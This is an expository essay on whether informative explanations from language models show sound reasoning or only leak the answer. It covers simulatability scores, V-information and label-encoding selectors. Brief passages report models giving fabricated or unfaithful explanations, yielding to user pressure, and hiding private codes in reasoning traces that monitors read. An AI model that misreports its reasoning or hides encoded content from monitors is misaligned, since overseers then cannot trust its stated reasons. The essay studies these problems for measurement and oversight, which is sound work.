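# Does an Informative Explanation Show Good Reasoning, or Has It Leaked the Answer?

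## What informativeness and label leakage mean

In natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, an explanation is a text, or a selected part of the input, given as the reason for an answer. Many papers call it a rationale. Crowd workers write explanations for datasets, and language models write them alongside their own answers. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of explanations. Researchers used these datasets to improve models' accuracy, to train models to explain themselves, and to judge the explanations models produce.

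Judging is hard, because one answer can have many good explanations and a comparison with a single reference text proves little. A common alternative is to try the explanation on a reader. The reader, called a simulator, may be a person or another model. It tries to predict the answer from the question alone, and then from the question together with the explanation. The improvement is the explanation's informativeness:

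informativeness = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question alone

An explanation can raise this score by supplying a reason or by revealing the answer. Researchers call the latter "label leakage", where the label is the answer to be predicted.

### One answer, three explanations

Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, discuss a multiple-choice question about what would no longer be true of a basketball that had a hole in it but kept its general shape. The options are "punctured", "popular in america", "full of air", "gone" and "round", and the correct one is "full of air". Consider three explanations of that answer:

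- a bare restatement: "The answer is 'full of air'."
- a vacuous sentence: "A basketball with a hole in it would not be full of air."
- a relevant fact: "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it."

The fact about air comes from CoS-E, a collection of crowd-written explanations for common-sense questions; the other two were invented for comparison. All three lead a careful reader to "full of air". If readers get the question right 60% of the time unaided and every time with help, each explanation scores 40 points. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) criticize accuracy-based scores in general because a vacuous sentence that only joins the question to the answer can score as well as one that adds a reason.

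The fact about air is different because the reader has to combine it with the question. Sun and colleagues class it as non-leaking, but someone who saw only that sentence and the five options might still guess well, since only one option mentions air.

### Whose answer the reader predicts

The gold label is the answer the dataset records as correct, and the predicted label is the answer the model gave. When the two match, an explanation is equally informative about both. When the model errs, the labels differ, and an explanation can help a reader predict one but not the other. Suppose a model answers "round" and adds that a ball with a hole in it goes flat. A reader who trusts that sentence will predict the model's answer correctly but get the question wrong. If the model had answered "round" but given the fact about air instead, the reader would have got the question right but mispredicted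 the model's answer.

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports on models under pressure from a user who pushes a wrong option. In some runs, the reasoning trace (the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer) reached the correct option, but the model then gave an incorrect one. Such a trace is informative about the gold label, which is the correct answer, but misleading about the predicted label, which is the answer the model gave.

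Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, scored the simulator on how well it predicted the model's own output. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, scored it against gold labels because they added heavy noise to the inputs, which often made the models' outputs too garbled to predict. A score against gold labels measures how much an explanation helps with the task, so an explanation can score highly by pointing to the gold label even when the model chose a different one.

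### Soundness, faithfulness and plausibility

"Good reasoning" covers two properties, soundness and faithfulness. An explanation is sound if its stated reasons are true and support the answer, which anyone who knows the subject can check without access to the model. It is faithful if it reflects the computation by which the model reached the answer.

Neither is the same as plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many authors conflate faithfulness and plausibility. They imagined a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. They thought a convincing but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case. Their companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*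 (2020), defines plausibility so that it does not depend on whether the model was right either.

The basketball question shows that an explanation can be sound and plausible without being faithful. Suppose a model picks "full of air" only because "hole" and "air" often occurred together in its training data, and then gives the fact about air as its explanation. That explanation is unfaithful because the fact played no part in the choice. Citing the word association would have been faithful, but it would have given no reason to believe the answer.

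Experimenters can produce a similar split on purpose. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), they inserted into a model's trace a reason for leaving something out of its answer, then asked the model why it had left it out. One category of reply, "fabricated explanation", covers those that give some other specific reason, such as the time period or the selection criteria.

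A model's stated reasons can also improve without revealing much about its computation. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to act or abstain. Reinforcement learning raised the rate at which the stated reason matched the correct one from 0.378 to as much as 0.474, but the paper cautions that this agreement does not show that the explanation reflects how the model made the decision.

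### Before the answer or with the answer in view

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CoS-E, separates reasoning, where the explanation comes before the answer, from rationalization, where the writer already has the answer. For the paper's language models, the two modes differed in the prompt. The reasoning prompt gave the question and the options, followed by "commonsense says". The rationalization prompt gave the question, the options, the answer and the word "because". *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the same contrast in symbols. A trace R comes from the distribution P(R | Q) if it is written from the question Q alone, and from P(R | Q, A) if the answer A is also visible.

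The human explanations in the best-known datasets are rationalizations. Rajani and colleagues showed crowd workers the correct option and asked why it was the most appropriate. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, did the same for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts, or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). So a model that learns from these datasets to explain before answering imitates people who already knew the answer.

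Seeing the answer changes what a model writes. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one model solved the same 935 mathematics problems under two prompts. One prompt hid the answer, and the other showed it and asked for a reasoning trace that arrived at it. The researchers applied the same correctness check to both sets of traces and kept only those that ended with the correct answer. That answer appeared in the first fifth of the trace in 26.6% of cases when it was hidden from the model, and in 47.4% when it was shown.

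Seeing the correct answer can also improve a model's explanations. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) reports that human annotators gave higher ratings to explanations the model wrote after seeing the correct label. When given a wrong label, the model misread the input and wrote redundant, chaotic text.

An answer that comes after an explanation does not necessarily depend on it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the written reasoning with ellipses. In 18 of 20 model-dataset pairs, the answer changed at most 20% of the time, so most of those answers evidently did not depend on the reasoning.

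### Forms of leakage

Leakage is easiest to spot when an explanation states the answer verbatim. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, made test cases by adding "The answer is True" to explanations for true-or-false questions. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) counts only explicit statements like this as leakage. Its automatic judge looks for the point where a trace contains the complete correct answer, and is instructed not to infer an answer the text doesn't state.

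A search for the answer's exact words misses paraphrases of it. Sun and colleagues quote a CoS-E explanation for the answer "discount store" that reads, in full, "discount shop retail shop". Vacuous sentences are similar in that they turn the question into a statement with the answer filled in, as in Chen and colleagues' example, "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

A writer can give the answer away without mentioning it, by ruling out every other option. One question in the same family of datasets asks what you wait alongside in a reception area, with the options "motel", "chair", "hospital", "people" and "hotels". Part of one explanation rules out everything except "people". Rajani and colleagues noticed crowd workers resorting to elimination. In ECQA, a later dataset that reworked the CoS-E explanations, annotators had to argue against each wrong option as well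 as for the right one.

Wording typical of one label is harder to notice, because each explanation can look fine on its own. In e-SNLI, annotators tended to write "Just because … doesn't mean …" for neutral pairs and "… implies …" for entailment. A model could learn those habits and ignore the reasons. Camburu and colleagues searched for explanations that were little more than such templates, and sent 11% of the dataset back for rewriting. Sentence order can also leak the answer. Sun and colleagues found that every ECQA explanation starts with the correct option. But "X implies Y" is sometimes the actual reason, and as Wiegreffe and Marasović point out, a template-like explanation is not always incorrect.

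The hardest case is a valid argument whose conclusion is the label. For example, the premise "A woman is in the park" contradicts the hypothesis "There is no person in the park". Camburu and colleagues observe that "A woman is a person" correctly explains the contradiction. It would also explain why the premise entails "A person is in the park", so it does not reveal the label on its own. An annotator could instead write that there cannot be no person in the park if a woman is there. A reader could then infer "contradiction" without seeing either sentence, although the underlying reason is the same.

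People also attach different labels to the same reason. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes an annotator who judged one claim against a text and against an image, and changed the label from neutral to contradiction. Both explanations were about whether the scene could be placed in Colorado. A relevant reason may therefore still leave a reader unsure of the label.

Whether the argument about the park leaks depends on the definition. Hase and colleagues say an explanation leaks whenever the simulator can predict the model's output from the explanation alone, which is plainly true of the longer wording. Jiang and colleagues count only the cues that a small, lightly trained model can exploit, because they assume such a model cannot follow reasoning. Under their definition, an argument that takes some reasoning to follow might not count as leaking.

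The argument for the broad definition is that a reader who can work out the answer without the question may not be using the reasons either, and the score does not show whether they are. But arguments normally end by stating their conclusions, and penalising this would favour explanations that leave the conclusion out. Peng and colleagues, who measure how much of an answer can be recovered from a trace, take a position in between. They expect valid reasoning to predict the answer to some degree, and treat only a disproportionately high score as a sign that the trace encodes it.

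### Four views of the score

Some researchers consider informativeness a usable measure without any correction for leakage. An explanation is meant to help somebody, and better predictions are direct evidence that it does. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured rationale quality by the uncorrected difference in accuracy. When one of them scored a sample by hand, the results agreed with the automatic metric 82.5% of the time. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes prediction by people or model judges as a special case of faithfulness, and uses it to measure how useful explanations are. The basketball question poses a difficulty for this view, because telling readers the answer helps them predict it more than any other explanation could.

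Others would keep the score and remove the leakage. Hase and colleagues average the gain separately over leaking and non-leaking explanations, Chen and colleagues measure what an explanation adds to a vacuous sentence, and Jiang and colleagues train the predictor to ignore leaky words. This is hard in practice because, as Jiang and colleagues concede, leaky and non-leaky content are deeply entangled in ordinary prose. Even a score free of leakage would not establish that an explanation is sound. Jiang and colleagues say that their score does not directly test whether an explanation is factual, and the metric of Chen and colleagues can be positive for a wrong answer if the text supports that answer and adds something new.

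A more relaxed view is that leakage is normal in good explanations. Hase and colleagues hold this view even though they built a correction for leakage. They write that they "do not think label leakage means an explanation is bad", and they estimate that most human explanations leak. Sun and colleagues agree that leakage does not make an explanation less useful to a human reader, though they think it matters when a model trains on the text. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that an explanation ought to depend on the predicted label as well as the input, in which case we should expect it to show some sign of the label. This view seems right, but it does not help anyone tell a good explanation that leaks from an empty one that leaks.

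The most sceptical position is that no score based on the label can show how a model reasoned. Jacovi and Goldberg support this with an imaginary system that explains a model's predictions by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model at the right times and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on gold labels or user performance.

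Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reach a similar conclusion about a tool that turns a model's internal activations into English and then back into activations. The tool's developers count a description as successful if converting it back restores the original activations. Šekrst and Geld reply that a description can contain enough information to identify a state and still misdescribe what the state does. Their argument applies here only by analogy, because the description is used to recover an activation rather than an answer.

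Even the sceptics leave room for counting it against an explanation when it fails to predict the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg identify, without endorsing, an assumption in the literature which implies that an interpretation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. Wiegreffe and colleagues likewise regard a link between label and explanation as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. On this reasoning, successfully predicting the model's answer does little to show that an explanation is faithful.

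*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) addresses leakage by changing what the reader has to predict. In its test, readers see the model's original answer, with or without the explanation, and then predict the model's answers to altered versions of the question. An explanation that only repeats the original answer therefore gives them no new information.

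## What information about the label can prove in theory

Accuracy is a coarse score because it ignores how sure a reader is. If an explanation raises a reader's confidence in the right answer from 55% to 95%, accuracy does not change, because they would have guessed correctly either way. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures the change in certainty. It can also be used to prove what any score of this kind can show.

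### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about an answer Y:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Entropy is measured in bits. A yes/no question with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, and a question whose answer is certain has an entropy of 0.

Write X for the question and R for the explanation. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once the reader has seen the question, and H(Y | X, R) is what remains after both. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

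I(Y; R | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R)

This is informativeness again, in bits instead of percentage points.

Suppose the question is whether a ferry sailed on a given day, and the reader knows only that it sails on 70% of days. The reader's uncertainty is −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3), or 0.881 bits. Now suppose every explanation reports whether the wind was light that day. The wind is light on 75% of days, and the ferry sails on 90% of them. On the other days, it stays in port 90% of the time. Either report leaves the reader 90% sure of one answer, with 0.469 bits of uncertainty.

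| Explanation | Certainty | Uncertainty left (bits) | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70% | 0.881 | – |
| "The wind was light." | 90% | 0.469 | 0.412 |
| "The answer is yes." | 100% | 0 | 0.881 |
| "The wind was light and the engine was working, and the ferry always sails when both are true." | 100% | 0 | 0.881 |

Each row assumes that the reader gets an equally good explanation on days when the ferry stayed in port.

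These scores are averages over many days. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, score a single case by taking the logarithm of the probability the reader assigns to the correct answer with the text and subtracting the logarithm of the probability without it. If the wind was light and the ferry sailed, the report scores log₂(0.9/0.7), or 0.363 bits. If the wind was light but the ferry stayed in port, the same report scores log₂(0.1/0.3), or −1.585 bits. The report was true both times, so a negative score for one explanation doesn't prove that the explanation is false.

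### Why the reader has to be limited

Shannon's formulas assume a reader with unlimited computing power who knows every regularity in the data. For that reader, H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the answer Y given the question X, is zero whenever the question logically determines the answer, as it does in mathematics. Because there is no uncertainty left to reduce, even a perfect proof adds 0 bits of information about the answer.

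*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) proves a related result about language models that diagnose algebra misconceptions from a student's answer. If a model writes its reasoning trace using only the problem, the student's answer and independent randomness, the trace adds zero conditional mutual information about the student's true misconception, no matter how many steps it has. Only something new from the student, such as written working or another answer, can add any.

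This result means that when explanations are scored against the gold label with an unlimited reader, a writer who has only the question can never score above zero, but a writer who saw the answer first can. The measure would therefore reward rationalization but not reasoning. The result does not extend to the model's own answer. The model chooses that answer after writing the trace, so the trace can be highly informative about what the model will answer without adding any information about which answer is correct.

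Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, see this as a general fault in Shannon's theory. Mathematicians gain knowledge by reasoning from axioms, and the program AlphaZero reached superhuman play from little more than the rules of its games, yet under that theory neither learns much. They conclude that information depends on the observer's computing power.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already built that dependence into a definition. They start from intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's sense, an encrypted message is as informative about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because an unlimited reader could decrypt it. For anyone else it is nearly worthless. So they fix a set of permitted readers, V, such as all the models one can get by training a particular neural network. Each reader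 f turns a text x into a probability f[x](y) for each answer y. The uncertainty is whatever the best permitted reader has left:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

V-information is how much a text lowers a reader's best achievable expected loss in predicting the label, where V is the set of functions the reader can use. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V is smaller, computation can increase V-information. For example, decrypting a message makes it usable to a reader who couldn't decrypt it. Similarly, a worked proof can score above zero for a reader who could not have found it.

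Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to measure what one text adds to another. For explanations, the formula becomes:

I_V(R → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, R)

The reader sees the explanation together with the question, so the explanation loses nothing by leaving out what the question already provides. Hewitt and colleagues, who studied the internal representations of language models, give the example of a representation that records a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous. On its own, this representation predicts parts of speech worse than a plain list of words would, but combining it with the list supplies the missing information.

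Researchers estimate the quantity by training one model on questions alone and another on questions with explanations, then comparing the probabilities the two models assign to the correct answers on unseen examples. Chen et al. and Jiang et al. both base their corrections for leakage on this quantity.

### A proof and a restatement

An explanation can score at most H_V(Y | X), the reader's initial uncertainty, because uncertainty cannot fall below zero. Every text that leaves the reader certain gets this maximum score. In the ferry example, the complete argument and "The answer is yes" both score 0.881 bits. The reader's uncertainty before and after reading is the same for both texts, so any rescaling that uses only those two values also gives them equal scores.

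Scoring each sentence in turn does not reliably catch the restatement, because the scores depend on the order of the sentences. Take an explanation that contains both the wind report and the bare answer. If the wind report comes first, it gets 0.412 bits and the answer gets the remaining 0.469. If the answer comes first, it gets all 0.881 and the wind report gets nothing. The total is the same in either order, which Finzi and colleagues identify as a general property of Shannon's measure. Scoring by sentence would therefore favour explanations that save the answer for the end, which a writer who knew the answer all along can easily do.

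The restatement also gets its full score only because it is always true. Suppose "The answer is yes" and "The answer is no" were each right 90% of the time, and occurred in the same proportions as light and rough wind. The bare answer would then score 0.412 bits, the same as the wind report. A tip from a fairly reliable source would get the same score as a genuine but incomplete reason.

A proof, by contrast, can convince someone who does not trust its author. Showing a route that visits every point in a network once proves that such a route exists, but it also reveals the route. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff describe proofs in which the recipient asks questions and has only a tiny chance of accepting a false statement. Some of these, called "zero-knowledge" proofs, convey nothing except that the statement is true. A reader can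 therefore have excellent grounds for believing an answer without knowing why it is true. A score based on the label measures only the reader's final confidence in the correct answer, not the reader's grounds or understanding.

### Whether a limited reader can tell them apart

One could reply that real readers can use a restatement such as "The answer is yes" more easily than a proof, which takes work to follow. A limited reader should therefore get different amounts of information from the two, and the difference might reveal which one is the restatement.

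Restatements are easier for a model to use. Jiang and colleagues computed conditional V-information, without their correction, for explanations of questions from StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of common-sense reasoning. A sentence stating the answer scored 0.673 and a vacuous sentence 0.505, but relevant facts collected by people scored 0.121. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the score measuring how easily a model can use a text, whereas a good explanation need not be easy to use. The gap may also be partly due to the facts not spelling out every step to the conclusion.

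The difference is in the wrong direction, because the answer alone explains the least but scores highest. Preferring low scores would not help, since irrelevant text scores low too. The difference also disappears once an argument states its conclusion. When Jiang and colleagues added the answer to the relevant facts, the score rose from 0.121 to 0.673, the same as for the answer alone.

An arithmetic example shows when the two can differ. Suppose a test asks whether a number has a divisor other than 1 and itself. For 8,051 the answer is yes, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Suppose also that 70% of the numbers in the test have such a divisor, and that the explanations for the other 30% are lines of arithmetic that look much the same.

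| Reader | Score of "83 × 97 = 8,051" | Score of "The answer is yes" |
|---|---|---|
| can find factors | 0 | 0 |
| can multiply but not find factors | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| can do neither | 0 | 0.881 |

The proof and the restatement get different scores only for readers who cannot follow the proof. For those readers, the proof scores no higher than a random string of digits. The middle column also shows that a more able reader can gain either more or less from the same explanation than a less able one. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the set of readers can only lower the uncertainty, but this applies both with and without the explanation, so the difference between the two uncertainties can grow or shrink.

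Without the assumption about the other explanations, a multiplication could appear only when the answer is yes. A reader who cannot multiply could then learn that a multiplication sign means "yes" and get the full 0.881 bits from the sign alone. The false equation "83 × 96 = 8,051" would give that reader just as much information. V-information is calculated using the best reader in the permitted set, so a shortcut counts in full if even one of those readers can exploit it.

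If an explanation helps a strong reader but not a weak one, using it evidently takes some work, but that work need not be reasoning. For example, shifting each letter of "yes" thirteen places along the alphabet gives "lrf", which helps only a reader who can break the code. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can hold a great deal of information about a label even when a given reader can extract very little of it.

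The meaning of a high score therefore depends on which readers belong in V, and the theory does not settle that. Hewitt and colleagues call the choice a hypothesis about how the text and the label are related, and advise basing it on reasons outside the theory. Anyone who treats a high score as evidence of reasoning needs separate evidence that the chosen readers reached their predictions by following the reasons in the text.

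### What a reasoning trace reveals about an output

So far the reader has been predicting an answer. People who monitor language models often want to know something about an output instead, such as whether a program really solves the problem or only cheats its tests. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ask when a reasoning trace can help. Let X be the prompt, R the trace, O the output and F the property of interest, which must depend only on the prompt and the output. They prove that:

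I(O; R | X) = I(F; R | X) + I(O; R | F, X)

The left side is all the information the trace gives about the output beyond what the prompt gives. The right side splits this into information about the property and information about the rest of the output. Neither part can be negative, so a trace that reveals nothing about the output also reveals nothing about the property. Information about the output is therefore necessary for detecting the property, but it is not sufficient, because all of it may concern the rest of the output. For example, a trace might reveal which of two equally likely names a program gives to a variable. That is one bit about the output, but it doesn't help detect cheating if the name has nothing to do with cheating.

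Anwar and colleagues also show that the trace can improve an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 I(F; R | X)), with the information measured in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). This bound is loose. In the ferry example, the wind report's 0.412 bits give a bound of 76 percentage points, but the actual gain is 20.

They note that a trace meets the necessary condition whenever the model needs it to do the task, but so does an after-the-fact explanation or a trace containing excerpts from the output. This is because mutual information is symmetric. R always carries as much information about O as O does about R, so the value is the same whether the output came from the trace or the model wrote the trace to fit an output it had already chosen.

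If a trace is a complete copy of the output, a reader can work out every property F from it, which makes it ideal for detecting cheating. But it does not show how the model produced the output. Two models can produce the same output from the same prompt in different ways, so how a model produced its output is not a property of the prompt and output, and the theorem does not cover it. A trace can therefore be as informative about the output as possible without being faithful.

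Real monitors fall short of the ideal, and Anwar and colleagues attribute the gap to two errors. A monitor may mispredict the output from the trace, or it may misjudge the property even when it has the output right. A model that monitors its own traces avoids the first error because it uses the same process that turns its traces into outputs. But this also makes it the monitor best able to use any private code in those traces.

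Researchers disagree about whether a strong link between trace and answer is desirable. Anwar and colleagues use the mutual information between trace and output as a training reward. Peng and colleagues, whose models see the answer before writing the trace, call the dependence "anchoring" and try to reduce it. Their model first writes an outline S and then the trace R. If Q is the question and A is the answer, the total anchoring is I(A; S | Q) + I(A; R | Q, S). They warn against reducing the first term to zero, because an outline that carries no information about the answer may be too generic to guide the reasoning, and the dependence can then return in the trace.

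### Why a tautology does not explain

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) say that an explanation answers "why?" and not only "what?". On their account, it consists of general laws and particular facts, all true, that together entail the event. They add that a fully adequate explanation would have let someone predict the event if they had had it in time. This supports testing explanations by prediction, since a text that leaves the answer open would fail their standard. However, a text that only states the answer, such as "The answer is yes", also entails it.

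Hempel and Oppenheim require that the event should not follow from the particular facts alone. The law of gravitation, together with the fact that Mary is blonde and blue-eyed, does not explain why Mary is blonde, because that fact already entails that she is blonde without the law. Some overlap between reasons and conclusion is harder to rule out. Suppose the ferry always sails in light wind, the wind was light, and so the ferry sailed. The premise "the wind was light" and the conclusion "the ferry sailed" both entail "the wind was light or the ferry sailed", so they share some content. Hempel and Oppenheim state a theorem that such overlap occurs in every explanation of a single event that needs a particular fact. They decline to set a limit on the overlap, because ordinary usage gives no guidance and any line would be arbitrary. Logic alone therefore supplies no threshold for how much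 of the label an explanation may contain.

Their last condition is more useful. They point out that one can "explain" why Mount Everest is snowcapped with the law that all metals conduct heat, by adding the premise that Mount Everest is snowcapped if the Eiffel Tower, when made of metal, conducts heat. The conclusion follows, but the only way to verify the premise is to look at Mount Everest. So they require that one could, in principle, verify the particular facts without verifying the conclusion. "The wind was light" meets this requirement because a weather station's records can confirm it, but "The answer is yes" does not, because confirming it requires finding out whether the ferry sailed.

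Aristotle set a similar requirement in *Posterior Analytics*. The premises of a demonstration must be better known than the conclusion, prior to it, and the cause of it. Circular proof fails because it shows only that if a thing is so, it is so, which he calls "an easy way of proving anything". He adds that the number of steps in the circle makes no difference. By that standard, a long trace that assumes its answer at the start is no better than a one-line restatement of the answer.

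But valid arguments also seem to contain their conclusions. In *The enduring scandal of deduction*, Floridi and D'Agostino (2009) discuss the usual view that a deduction conveys nothing beyond its premises. They object that this view conflicts with how hard it can be to work out what follows from a set of premises, and they propose a series of logics for reasoners with limited resources, each requiring more computation than the one before. Like V-information, this explains how someone can learn something from a proof, but it does not distinguish a proof from a leaked answer.

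Hempel and Oppenheim reply differently to the charge of circularity. They accept that the premises contain the content of the conclusion, but argue that explanation is still not trivial because the laws apply to far more than the single event. For example, a rule that the ferry sails whenever the wind is light and the engine is working applies tomorrow as well as today, while "The answer is yes" applies only today. A score computed from today's answer does not measure this difference.

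## Explanations that encode the answer without stating it

Many explanation methods select part of the input, such as a few words of a review or a few pixels of an image, and present it as the reason for the answer. The choice of what to show can leak the label, even though these methods add no text of their own and so cannot state the answer unless the input does.

Suppose an explainer reads film reviews, half of them positive and half negative, and shows one word from each. It shows "the" if the review is positive and "a" if it is negative. Every review contains both words, so neither is evidence about the film. But a reader who has studied enough of these explanations alongside the correct labels will work out the rule, and can then predict every label without seeing the rest of the review. Each explanation gives this reader the full 1 bit of information about the label, and gives 0 bits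 to anyone who doesn't know the rule. The explainer has encoded the label in its choice of which word to show, rather than conveying it through the word's meaning.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) called the problem "degeneration" and gave the example of an explainer that shows the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved that a common way of training explainers rewards this kind of encoding.

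### Training a selector and a predictor together

The methods they criticize use two neural networks. The selector sees the whole input and decides which features (words, pixels or measurements) to show. The predictor sees only those features, with a blank in place of each of the others, and predicts the label. Training adjusts both networks to maximize the average of

log q(y | shown features and blanks) − λ × (number of features shown)

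Here q is the probability the predictor gives to the correct label y, and λ is the penalty for showing a feature. The selector is meant to find the few features that matter, but the formula rewards any selection from which this particular predictor can recover the label, and the predictor can learn from the positions of the blanks.

Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as there are possible labels, then in the best-scoring pair of networks the selector shows the predictor at most one feature per input. The selector computes the label from the input and shows the feature whose position stands for that label. The predictor can then get the label from the position, whatever the feature's value. Showing a second feature would add a penalty of λ without improving the prediction.

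They demonstrated this on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, with a method called L2X that fixes the number of selected features in advance. Each image has 784 pixels, and ten pixel positions are enough to encode the ten digits. The predictor identified the digit 96.0% of the time from a single selected pixel per image, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw whole images. One pixel's brightness cannot distinguish ten digits that well, so the pixel's position must have encoded the digit.

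Larger selections can carry more information. For example, there are 307,721 ways to show at most two of 784 pixels. Jethani and colleagues extend their result to cases where the input doesn't fully determine the label. In these cases, different selections can stand for different degrees of confidence.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that a selector can accidentally create a link between the text it picks and the label. They had a selector pick about 10% of each beer review without regard to the label, and trained a predictor on these fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% from the same fragments, so they evidently contained little sentiment. However, the first predictor's accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews, and it may simply have memorized the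 training fragments. Liu and colleagues therefore add a third network that searches each review for fragments that push the predictor towards a wrong label, and train the predictor to give even odds on those fragments.

### Leaving out why a feature matters

An explanation can encode information it leaves out, even when everything it shows is relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, a heart scan is a good guide to risk. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could show only the heart scan when troponin is abnormal and only the X-ray when it is normal. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from the kind of image it receives.

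Their second lemma covers features like troponin, whose only role is to decide which other features matter. If each branch of the decision uses a different set of features, the training formula favours leaving out the branching feature, because including it adds a penalty of λ and gives the predictor no new information. A doctor who relied on the explanations would wrongly conclude that troponin played no part. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) calls this kind of problem "feature leakage", because the selection reveals the value of a feature it leaves out.

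Jethani and colleagues tested the lemma on artificial data with eleven features, where the sign of the eleventh determined which of the others produced the label. The eleventh feature therefore mattered in every case, but L2X and a similar method, INVASE, included it in only 24% to 62% of cases. In theory, they should never have included it. Jethani and colleagues attributed the difference to incomplete training in INVASE and, in L2X, to a limit on the number of features that was high enough to include the eleventh without penalty.

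*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) shows that the branches need not use different features, because hiding a feature can reveal its value. Suppose a café's profit depends on different drinks in warm and cold weather. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day and show it on every cold one, and the predictor will learn that a blank means "warm". If warm and cold days are equally common, the explanations can omit temperature half the time with no loss of accuracy. In similar artificial data, INVASE identified the branching feature about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. Omitting that feature accounted for nearly all of INVASE's misses. Correcting this would have raised the share of relevant features it found from 83–90% to more than 99%.

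### Checking with random selections

Jethani and colleagues point out that a new model trained to predict from the explanations can learn the code too, just as a reader can learn what "the" and "a" stand for. Its accuracy is therefore not a reliable check for encoded answers. The same problem applies to ROAR, an earlier evaluation method that retrains a model on inputs altered according to the explanations. *Don't be fooled* (2023) repeats the warning.

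Jethani and colleagues propose a check called EVAL-X, which trains the evaluator on random selections instead. During training, a coin flip determines whether the evaluator sees each feature, regardless of the input or the label. The pattern of blanks therefore carries no information about the label, so the evaluator can't learn to infer the label from it. An ideally trained evaluator gives the true probability of each label based only on the values it sees. The researchers then give it the explainer's selections. In the film example, it would give even odds when shown "the", because that word appears in every review.

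On the handwritten digits, the two ways of scoring gave very different results:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing. Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to train its predictor on random selections, so the selector and predictor can't jointly develop a code for the answer. They also asked two radiologists to rank four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57, so here the explanations that scored well under EVAL-X were also more useful to experts.

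EVAL-X relies on one evaluator model to predict accurately from every possible selection of features. Eleven features give only 2,048 selections, so Jethani and colleagues could train a separate model for each as a comparison. Those models gave somewhat higher scores, but REAL-X still ranked first. The same comparison isn't feasible for 784 pixels because there are too many possible selections.

Ellinson and colleagues replace each hidden value with a random value of the same feature instead of leaving it blank, so that the predictor cannot easily tell which values the selector hid. The method identified the branching feature in a median of 100% of cases. Its theoretical guarantee requires replacements that fit the values shown, but in practice they draw each replacement independently.

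### A definition of encoding

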